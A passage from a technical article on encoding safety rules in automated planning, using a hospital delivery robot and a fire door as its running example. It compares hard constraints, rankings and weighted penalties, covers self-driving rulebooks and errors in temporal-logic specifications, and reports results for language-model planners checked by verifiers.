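The priority between the goal and the restore constraints is less clear. Under the formal definition, the agent may leave a condition unrestored only if the goal itself requires the condition to be false, as when the user asks for a file to be uncompressed. In the accompanying explanation, the goal also takes priority if the only way to achieve it leaves a file uncompressed as a side effect. The planning procedure follows this broader rule, since it abandons any cleanup goal it can't achieve.

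Weld and Etzioni preferred constraints to a numerical measure of harm partly because constraints need less computation. A planner can stop at the first plan that satisfies its constraints, but it may have to examine every plan to find the best one. They left open whether an agent could make trade-offs with less computation. They also recognised that a ban does not suit every kind of harm. For example, an agent has to break some eggs to make an omelette, so what matters is how many it breaks.

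### Weights that imitate a ranking

A weighted sum can reproduce a lexicographic order if each weight is greater than the largest possible total from all lower levels combined. Suppose the hospital ranks fire doors above ordinary doors and ordinary doors above time, and no plan takes more than 40 minutes.

| Level | Largest possible number | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| fire doors opened | 2 | 246 |
| ordinary doors left open at the end | 5 | 41 |
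| minutes | 40 | 1 |

Time can add at most 40 to the penalty, so an ordinary door needs a weight of 41. Time and ordinary doors together can add at most 40 + 5 × 41 = 245, so a fire door needs a weight of 246. Any plan that opens a fire door then has a higher total penalty than any plan that opens none.

These weights depend on the limits in the table. If the hospital adds a sixth ordinary door, the lower levels can reach 286, and a plan that opens a fire door may have the lowest total penalty. The engineer then has to raise the fire-door weight to 287, even though nothing about fire doors has changed. If plans can be arbitrarily long, no fixed weight is large enough. Weights also fail if a violation can be arbitrarily small. If the top level measured the seconds for which a fire door is open, with a weight of 246 per second, opening it for a hundredth of a second would add a penalty of 2.46,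 which is less than the penalty for three extra minutes.

Gerevini and Long offer a way around unlimited plan length. For a constraint C that should always matter more than time, they suggest

```
(:metric minimize
  (+ (is-violated C) (- 1 (/ 1 (total-time)))))
```

However long the plan, 1 − 1/*T* stays below 1, so time can never outweigh a violation but still decides between plans that are equal on C. They state that this metric always prefers a plan that satisfies C. In fact, this holds only if every plan has a total time of at least 1, since 1 − 1/*T* is otherwise negative and has no lower limit. The choice of time unit can therefore reverse the result:

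| Route | Value with time in minutes | Value with time in hours |
|---|---|---|
| fire door, 2 minutes | 1 + 1 − 1/2 = 1.5 | 1 + 1 − 30 = −28 |
| yard, 4 minutes | 1 − 1/4 = 0.75 | 1 − 15 = −14 |
| yard, 40 minutes | 1 − 1/40 = 0.975 | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 |

The planner chooses the plan with the lowest value, so the robot goes through the yard if the model's time unit is minutes and opens the fire door if it is hours.

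### Hard constraint, ranking or penalty

The table compares four ways of treating the rule "the fire door is always closed". In the last two columns, every valid plan must deliver the package.

| Situation | Hard constraint | Rule first, then delivery, then time | Delivery required; rule first, then time | Delivery required; penalty of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yard takes 4 minutes | yard | yard | yard | yard |
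| yard takes 40 minutes | yard | yard | yard | fire door |
| side entrance locked | no plan | stay in depot | fire door | fire door |
| fire door open at the start | no plan | go through | go through | go through |

A rule at the top of a ranking has the same effect as a hard constraint as long as some plan obeys both the rule and any hard requirements. When no such plan exists, a hard constraint leaves the planner with no plan, whereas a planner using the ranking selects the plan that violates the rule least. If the side entrance is locked and the delivery ranks below the rule, the planner keeps the door closed and skips the delivery. If the delivery is a hard requirement, the planner opens the door even though the safety rule is ranked first.

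A hard constraint also holds in every plan that a correct planner returns, however poor the plan is in other ways. Whether a plan satisfies a preference, ranked or weighted, depends on how thoroughly the planner searches. A planner that runs out of time may return a valid plan that goes through the fire door because it has not yet found the one that goes through the yard.

The main argument for strict priority is that the planner never accepts a violation for the sake of convenience. The safety officer therefore doesn't need to know how long the detour may become or how many deliveries the robot will make. Ranking a closed fire door above a quick delivery is also easier than deciding how many minutes of delay keeping the door closed is worth.

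The drawback of a strict ranking is that a tiny gain on a higher priority outweighs any loss on a lower one. This matters most when actions carry only some probability of a violation. Suppose the robot carries an antidote and has two routes. On the first, it has a one-in-a-million chance of knocking the fire door open and a 50 per cent chance of arriving in time. On the second, these chances are two in a million and 99 per cent. If keeping the door shut ranks first, the robot must take the first route, even though half the deliveries fail. If staying in the depot carries no risk to the door, the robot must stay there forever. Weld and Etzioni's agent avoids this problem only because they assume complete information and actions with predictable effects.

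The second route adds 0.000001 to the risk of an open door and 0.49 to the chance of a successful delivery, so with penalties the robot would take it unless an open door were more than 490,000 times as bad as a failed delivery. The hospital could get the same result from a ranking by treating every risk below one in 100,000 as zero, so that the routes tie on the top-ranked goal and the choice depends on the chance of delivery, but somebody would then have to justify the threshold.

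Penalties allow such trade-offs but need weights that may be impossible to justify. Gerevini and Long print the metric for one problem from the 2006 competition, in which trucks buy goods at markets. It has eleven weights between 1 and 13. Two rules about the balance between goods get the highest weight because they are "very important" in this problem. Yet a plan is penalised less for breaking one of these rules once than for breaking two preferences with weights 12 and 2. It is unclear from the metric whether the organisers intended this.

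### Planners for preferences

HPlan-P, the extension of TLPlan from the 2006 competition, translates each preference into an automaton. It then searches for better and better plans, as Baier, Hussell and colleagues (2006) describe in *Planning with Temporally Extended Preferences by Heuristic Search*. The planner stores the value of the best plan so far and computes an optimistic value for each unfinished plan, assuming that the plan will satisfy the goal and every preference whose automaton does not yet rule it out. If this optimistic value is worse than the best so far, the planner discards that plan.

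If the metric counts only violations and HPlan-P has already found the violation-free route through the yard, it can discard any plan as soon as the plan opens the fire door. A revised description of HPlan-P, in ICAPS's *Workshop on Preferences and Soft Constraints in Planning* (2006), strengthens the estimate by also counting a preference as violated when the plan couldn't satisfy it even if actions never made facts false. Baier, Bacchus and McIlraith, in *A Heuristic Search Approach to Planning with Temporally Extended Preferences*, identify conditions under which the algorithm finds an optimal plan.

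In the competition results that Gerevini presented, SGPlan5 took first place and HPlan-P second in all five domains with qualitative preferences. SGPlan5 also took every first place for the other two kinds of preferences. *Constraint Partitioning for Solving Planning Problems with Trajectory Constraints and Goal Preferences* (Hsu, Wah and colleagues, 2007) describes its partitioning method.

*Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away* (Keyder and Geffner, 2009) shows that a planner needs no special methods for preferences about the final state. The compilation turns each preference into a hard goal that the planner can achieve with either of two actions. *Collect* has zero cost and requires the preference to be satisfied. *Forgo* requires it to be unsatisfied and has a cost equal to the preference's value. Both actions are available only after an action called *end*, which prevents any further use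 of the original actions.

An extra fact extends this to the fire door. The fact `never-opened` is true at the start, *open door* makes it false, and the preference is that it be true at the end. With a penalty of 10, the two plans become:

- *open door*, *go through*, *end*, *forgo*, at a cost of 2 + 10 = 12
- four moves through the yard, *end*, *collect*, at a cost of 4

The lowest-cost compiled plan always corresponds to the best plan for the original problem. Keyder and Geffner also fix the order in which the planner handles the preferences at the end, since ten preferences would otherwise allow over 3.6 million orders for every plan. The compilation can use the weights 246, 41 and 1 from the hospital's ranking, but not the bounded metric, because a plan's cost is the sum of its action costs and 1 − 1/*T* is not such a sum.

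On 180 problems from the 2008 competition, the best planner with built-in support for soft goals solved 71, while an optimal planner without it solved 78 of the compiled versions. In a separate test of planners that don't guarantee optimal plans, LAMA found the best plan for 97 of 110 compiled problems, going by the counts for each domain, while the best planner with built-in support did so for 34.

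An earlier study had found the opposite, that a cost-based planner did worse on compiled problems. Keyder and Geffner attribute this largely to the planner's uninformative heuristic, which led to plans that achieved none of the soft goals. A weak planner that treats safety rules as preferences could thus return valid plans that satisfy none of them, whereas it would return no plan if the rules were hard constraints.

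### Rulebooks for self-driving cars

A self-driving car often can't satisfy all its rules, but it still needs a plan. Minimum-violation planning therefore looks for the trajectory that violates the rules least, usually ranking violations lexicographically. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) generalises this approach for cars developed by nuTonomy. It has no concept of infeasibility, because a car whose options are all terrible must still choose the least terrible one.

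Each rule in a rulebook scores how badly a trajectory violates it. A speed-limit rule that gives 0 for compliance and 1 for any violation is "not very useful in practice", according to Censi and colleagues, because a car that has to break the limit briefly would not improve its score by slowing down again. They suggest measuring how long the car exceeds the limit, possibly multiplied by the greatest excess speed. This addresses PDDL3's problem with a broken `always`.

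A rulebook may leave some pairs of rules unranked. A trajectory *x* is at least as good as *y* if, for every rule that *x* violates more than *y* does, there is a higher-ranking rule that *x* violates less. Suppose a car passing a stationary vehicle can either stay in its lane, close to the vehicle, or cross the lane boundary to keep more clearance. If the rulebook does not rank lane keeping against clearance, neither option is better. In an experiment, the planned path crossed the boundary when clearance ranked higher and stayed in the lane when lane keeping ranked higher.

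Censi and colleagues let a designer put rules of equal rank on the same level and combine them in a weighted sum, so a rulebook can use strict priority between levels and penalties within them. A designer can add a rule at the lowest level without overturning any existing preference, whereas adding a rule to a weighted sum may require changing all the weights.

Another of their experiments shows that strict priority can lead to a collision at higher speed. According to the planner's estimate of the scene, two vehicles have suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead and are moving slowly towards the car, one of them on the wrong side of the road. The car is travelling at 9.5 metres per second and can't stop in time. If all collisions count equally, the best trajectory swerves into the opposite lane, where the car has more distance to brake and so hits at a lower speed. If avoiding at-fault collisions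 has strict priority, no reduction in speed can compensate for being at fault, so the car stays in its lane and hits the oncoming vehicle there at a higher speed.

NuTonomy's own rulebooks had about 15 rules in 2019. Censi and colleagues estimated that complete coverage of the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in about a dozen priority groups. They argue that the priorities that concern safety and liability should be settled by public debate and regulation, not by engineers.

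In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) tested how well such a ranking matches human judgment. They formalized 19 driving rules and sorted them into groups, so that a user can rank the groups instead of choosing among more than 10³⁵ possible orders of individual rules. They score violations by giving each rule the weight 2*ᵐ*, where *m* is the number of lower-ranking rules. For yes-or-no violations, this reproduces strict priority because 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2*ᵐ*⁻¹ is less than 2*ᵐ*. Other driving benchmarks, such as nuPlan and NAVSIM, combine their measures with weights that do not enforce a ranking.

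The test used pairs of trajectories from 92 traffic scenarios. People had already stated which trajectory in each pair they preferred, and the ranking agreed with the majority in about 81 per cent of cases. A random forest, a statistical model trained on such judgments, reached 82 per cent, and the median individual agreed with the majority in about 84 per cent. Strict priority therefore describes these judgments about as well as a trained model does. However, the comparison did not include rules about progress or comfort, so it provides little evidence of how much delay people would accept for safety.

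When Chang and colleagues reordered the groups for each scenario, always keeping the most safety-critical rules at the top, agreement rose to 86 per cent. They chose and scored these orders on the same data, so the improvement may be smaller in new scenarios. In one scenario, several pedestrians walk close to the car. The standard ranking favours swerving away from them, but most people preferred the car to hold its course, since the pedestrians had caused the violation by approaching it.

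The results also depend on how the rules measure violations. Scoring a trajectory by its largest breach of the required distance to other vehicles favours many small breaches over a single large one, and adding up all the breaches does the opposite. This choice changed the preferred trajectory in only six pairs. Checking whether just the centre of the car, instead of the whole car, was on the correct side of the road changed it in 69 pairs.

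## Whether the formula captures the intended safety requirement

If a correct planner returns a plan under the rule □door-closed, the fact door-closed is true in every state the model predicts for that plan. Smoke stays out of the ward only if the model also describes the real door correctly and the formula expresses what the hospital wants.

### A door that does not latch

In the hospital's model, *close door* makes door-closed true. Suppose the latch is worn and the real door swings open again once the robot lets go. Given the rule `(sometime-after (door-open) (door-closed))`, the planner returns *open door*, *go through*, *close door*. This plan satisfies the rule in the model, but the real door stays open.

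A plan validator catches the planner's mistakes, but it would accept this plan because it uses the same model, in which the door latches. The fault can be detected or planned for only if someone has considered that the latch might fail. To detect it, the robot needs a sensor on the latch and has to compare the reading with the predicted state. To plan for it, the engineer can give *close door* two possible outcomes in the model, and the robot then has to retry the action until the door latches.

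*SLoSa* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap for a desktop robot arm that stacks blocks. In 60 trials, a verifier accepted 36 plans, and the arm completed 27 of them. The other nine failed because the arm placed a block badly or the stack grew beyond its reach. None of these failures broke a safety rule, so they show a mismatch between one model and one arm and don't indicate how often such robots cause accidents.

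### An alarm that cannot sound

Suppose a hospital's rule is □(alarm → door-closed), but alarm can never be true in the model. Every plan then satisfies the rule, even one that leaves the door open throughout. The planner gives no warning, so the hospital may believe that the rule restricts its plans when it does not.

Verification researchers call this vacuity. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) gives a definition that goes back to Beer and colleagues, under which a formula is vacuous in one of its parts if replacing that part with any other formula never changes whether the model satisfies the whole. Here, □(alarm → door-open) also holds. A program only needs to try FALSE, because it is the hardest replacement to satisfy. The rule then becomes □(alarm → FALSE), which means the alarm never sounds.

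An engineer can use a planner to test whether the rule ever applies by giving it "alarm" as the goal. Any plan it finds shows a case where the rule applies. If the planner proves that no plan exists, the rule has no effect. If it runs out of time, the test is inconclusive. A second test, with the goal "alarm and door-open", shows whether a plan could break the rule. If the first goal is reachable and the second is not, the alarm can occur but never while the door is open, for example because the door closes automatically.

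The check takes little computation by the standards of verification. According to a theorem quoted in *LASA* (2025), a paper on computer chip security, its running time is at most about that of one ordinary check multiplied by the length of the formula. *Bounded Loops* (2026) reports that commercial verification tools now include it as standard.

A vacuity check doesn't show whether a rule is the right one. If a hospital wants the door closed whenever an alarm sounds, but someone types □(alarm → door-open) by mistake, the rule still passes as long as an alarm can sound. A vacuous rule can also be harmless. If a hospital uses the same rules for all its wards, a rule about alarms is vacuous in a ward that has none.

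Xu and colleagues use a stricter criterion when building planning problems. They keep a constraint only if it rules out the plan the planner would otherwise have chosen and still allows another. This works for testing planners, but a hospital should not delete a safety rule because its current plan already satisfies it.

### A hatch in the same wall

The hospital wants the fire door closed to keep smoke out of the ward. Suppose the same wall has a hatch for meal trays. The robot could open the hatch, push the package through to a second robot and leave the hatch open. The door stays closed, so the plan obeys the rule, but smoke can now reach the ward.

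To find such mistakes, the safety officer can judge some example trajectories, and an engineer can compare the verdicts with the formula's.

| Trajectory | □door-closed | Safety officer |
|---|---|---|
| robot goes through the yard | satisfied | acceptable |
| robot opens the fire door, goes through and closes it | violated | unacceptable |
| robot opens the hatch and leaves it open | satisfied | unacceptable |

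The last row shows the problem. The engineer can add hatch-closed to the rule. A better fix is to define a fact for the harm itself, such as "smoke can pass", which is true whenever any opening in the wall is open.

A formula can forbid opening the hatch only if someone thinks of the hatch and the model has a fact for it. If the model records only where the package is, the trajectory does not record the hatch being opened, so no formula can forbid it.

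### How people misread temporal formulas

Even someone who knows what the rule should be may write the wrong formula. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began studying such errors after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing linear temporal logic (LTL) in a talk, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. For *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), they asked students and researchers to translate short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, extended the work to LTLf, the finite-trace version of LTL, and to newcomers. The questions varied between groups, so the results are only roughly comparable.

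| Group | Logic | Wrong formulas | Wrong English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | LTL | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers who had met LTL before | LTL | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students, 2022 | LTL | 47% | 24% |
| 22 students who had studied LTL, 2023 | LTLf | 21% | 16% |
| 18 students who had studied LTL, 2024 | LTLf | 25% | 16% |
| 24 people reached through a research symposium on LTLf | LTLf | 34% | 20% |
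| 31 newcomers, before a lecture | LTL | 66% | 48% |
| 24 newcomers, after it | LTL | 63% | 39% |

In the 2022 study, the most common error in writing formulas was leaving out an "always". Suppose the hospital wants the door to stay closed once an alarm has sounded. The correct formula is □(alarm → □door-closed). Without the second □, the formula allows the robot to open the door as soon as the alarm stops. Many students also read "*f* until *g*" as if *g* never had to happen. Gerevini and Long's formula for `at-most-once` contains the same mistake.

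In the later study, 14 people made the same mistake with the sentence "Red is on exactly once". For the fire door, their formula would be

◇(door-open ∧ ○□door-closed).

It requires a state in which the door is open and after which it stays closed, but it says nothing about earlier states. The robot could open and close the door ten times and still comply. A correct LTLf formula is

door-closed U (door-open ∧ ●□door-closed),

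which keeps the door closed beforehand too. Eight of the wrong answers came from the symposium group, who may have been in a hurry, since the organisers had set aside only 15 minutes.

Reading a finished specification is also an unreliable way to check it. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, showed 62 people rules in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL for quantities that vary over time. The participants judged whether the rules would keep an agent in a capture-the-flag game out of harm and let it finish its task, and they were right 45 per cent of the time on average. They also tended to approve the specifications, which made them better at recognising good ones but more likely to accept bad ones, and accepting a bad specification is the more dangerous error in a safety review.

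### Letting a language model write the formula

A language model can translate the safety officer's sentence instead. In their talk *Eventually, Understanding*, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026) warn against trusting the translation without checking it. Their example is a request for a formula that means a red light is on in exactly one state, not necessarily the first. One candidate is *r* ∧ ◇□¬*r*, which requires the light to be on in the first state and lets it come on again any finite number of times.

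How well a language model translates a safety requirement depends partly on the target language. *CaStL* (2024) found that models rarely succeeded in writing the constraints field of a PDDL file directly, so it had them write short Python scripts that built the constraints. This also worked better than having them fill in a fixed data format. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) avoids text generation. A classifier answers a series of questions by choosing from fixed options, and its answers determine the LTL formula. On three benchmarks, this method was at least as accurate as the best language models that run locally, and it used up to ten times less time and energy.

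Accuracy figures are based on the assumption that each sentence has one right translation. Prasad, Austen and colleagues point out in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* that even a perfect language model would leave some questions for people to decide. For example, a rule that the fire door must be closed when the alarm sounds could apply only at the moment the alarm starts or for as long as it sounds, and the safety officer may not have considered the difference.

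An example easily distinguishes the two readings. Suppose the alarm starts while the door is closed, and the robot opens the door with the alarm still sounding. The first reading allows this and the second forbids it, so the officer can rule out one reading by judging whether the robot's behavior is acceptable, without reading a formula.

*Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026) describes ARTEMIS, a system built around such examples. A language model first rewrites the requirement in a restricted form of English in which every sentence has exactly one translation into temporal logic. If several versions are plausible, ARTEMIS looks for a trajectory that about half of them allow, so each verdict on whether a trajectory is acceptable removes about half the versions. With 16 versions, four verdicts are enough, whereas comparing versions in pairs could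 take 15. ARTEMIS also shows only the part of the requirement in question, which keeps the examples short.

ARTEMIS was 1.57 times as accurate as earlier methods on five sets of real requirements from fields such as aeronautics, health care and robotics. For requirements with more than ten candidates, it reduced checking effort by a factor of 2.5 on average and 10.8 at most.

PICK, Prasad and colleagues' tool, works similarly but allows for careless answers. It drops a candidate only after two verdicts against it, because in early trials with text patterns, dropping candidates after a single verdict led many users to eliminate all of them. In a study of LTL, people with almost no knowledge of the logic did as well as trained participants. They judged a median of 8 trajectories to choose among three candidates and 13 to choose among nine. PICK reports when no candidate survives, a sign that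 either the translations or the user's own wishes need to be reconsidered.

Neither tool would reveal that the candidate formulas omit the hatch. Both tools look for trajectories that some candidates accept and others reject, and if every candidate mentions only the door, the state of the hatch can't cause such a difference.

### Language models as planners

Some researchers skip the planner and ask a language model for the plan. *LexiCon* (Mantenoglou, Hazra et al., 2025) tests how well this works under PDDL3 constraints. Its program solves an ordinary planning problem, adds constraints that rule out the shortest plan but leave another possible, and translates the constrained problem into English with fixed templates. In one problem, an agent could reach a red ball in 4 actions without the constraints, but needs 14 when a green door must stay locked and two other constraints apply.

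LexiCon has five environments with 150 problems each and up to ten constraints per problem. OpenAI's o3 found a shortest valid plan for 76 per cent of the blocks-world problems with one constraint, 30 per cent with three, 26 per cent with five, 10 per cent with seven and none with ten. The other reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also got worse as constraints were added. Models without step-by-step reasoning did not find a shortest plan for any problem with more than one constraint.

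More constraints also make the shortest plan longer, so these results don't separate the difficulty of obeying rules from the difficulty of planning far ahead. Many of the models' errors were unrelated to the rules, such as trying to pick up a box without facing it or losing track of where things were.

In 2026, Xu and colleagues tested newer models on 200 prompts from four planning domains. They classified each answer by the first check it failed, following the order of the columns.

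| Planner | Unreadable | Impossible action | Breaks a constraint | Misses the goal | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 73% | 0.5% | 0% | 26.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 55.5% | 0% | 3.5% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained for the task | 2.5% | 25% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 70.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, trained for the task | 0.5% | 22% | 0% | 1.5% | 76% |

The third column is less reassuring than it looks because it includes only plans in which every action was possible. A plan that opened the fire door and later attempted something impossible would fall under "impossible action" instead. The first two rows probably understate what the models can do, since the models had to answer without reasoning step by step.

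The two Qwen models are small enough to run on a robot's own computer. Before training, neither solved any problems. They first learned from plans that a verifier had accepted, then by trial and error, with the verifier's result as the reward. A successful plan received 1 and an unreadable one −1. A safe plan that missed the goal always received more than a plan that broke a constraint, so the models could not increase their reward by breaking a constraint to reach the goal.

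How often the smaller model broke rules depended heavily on its training examples. When Xu and colleagues trained it only on problems without constraints, 80 per cent of its plans that reached the goal broke a rule. The figure was 5.4 per cent when they used training problems in which the rule changed the plan only half the time, and 0.8 per cent when the rule always changed the plan.

### Checking a plan before the robot acts

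A language model's plan is not guaranteed to be correct, but a program can check it, for example by formula progression, and return any errors to the model for another attempt. Xu and colleagues allowed up to three rounds of repair, which added little. A trained model with 8 billion parameters solved 74 per cent of the problems at the first attempt and 77.5 per cent after repair, while the untrained version rose from zero to 0.5 per cent. The check is useful mainly because it stops the remaining bad plans from reaching the robot.

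The check can also happen at other stages. *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026) checks a model's plan for contradictions with its temporal specification before computing the detailed controls, and finds that informative error messages made replanning more effective. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), an overview of such systems, includes SELP, SafeGate and LogicGuard. The SafeGate paper, *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026), describes tests on 230 expert-selected tasks. *EvoPlan* (2026) has a language model propose and repair plans for a wheeled robot. These four systems get their rules from very different sources.

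| System | Source of the rules | When it checks |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | contracts based on international safety standards | before writing code and before acting |
| SELP | a vote among several translations of the instruction | while the model writes the plan |
| EvoPlan | demonstrations | before and during each movement |
| LogicGuard | a critic's review of completed runs | in later steps |

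Each source has a different weakness. A vote can't correct a misreading that most of the translations share, and a system can't learn a rule about alarms from demonstrations in which no alarm sounds. LogicGuard removes rules that trigger too often, which makes sense if they are too strict. But the door rule would also trigger often if a robot kept trying to go through the fire door, and LogicGuard might then remove the rule when the hospital most needs it.

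Planning from a formal specification can also reduce performance. AutoTAMP uses a language model to translate instructions into signal temporal logic for a motion planner. According to the overview, on a task with only soft time constraints, a language model that planned the task directly succeeded 92 per cent of the time, compared with 82.5 per cent for AutoTAMP.

In the robot-arm experiment of Xu and colleagues, a language model that can read images wrote the problem file that the verifier used.

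| Step | Done by | Does the verifier check it? |
|---|---|---|
| read the blocks and the goal from two pictures | vision-language model | no |
| turn the safety rules from English into PDDL3 | vision-language model | no |
| choose the actions | Qwen3-4B | yes |
| move the blocks | the arm's fixed skills | no |

With the check in the third row, nobody has to trust the language model that chose the actions. A plan that passes obeys every constraint in the file, just as a plan from a correct classical planner would. But if the vision-language model leaves a rule out of the file, the verifier will accept a plan that breaks that rule.
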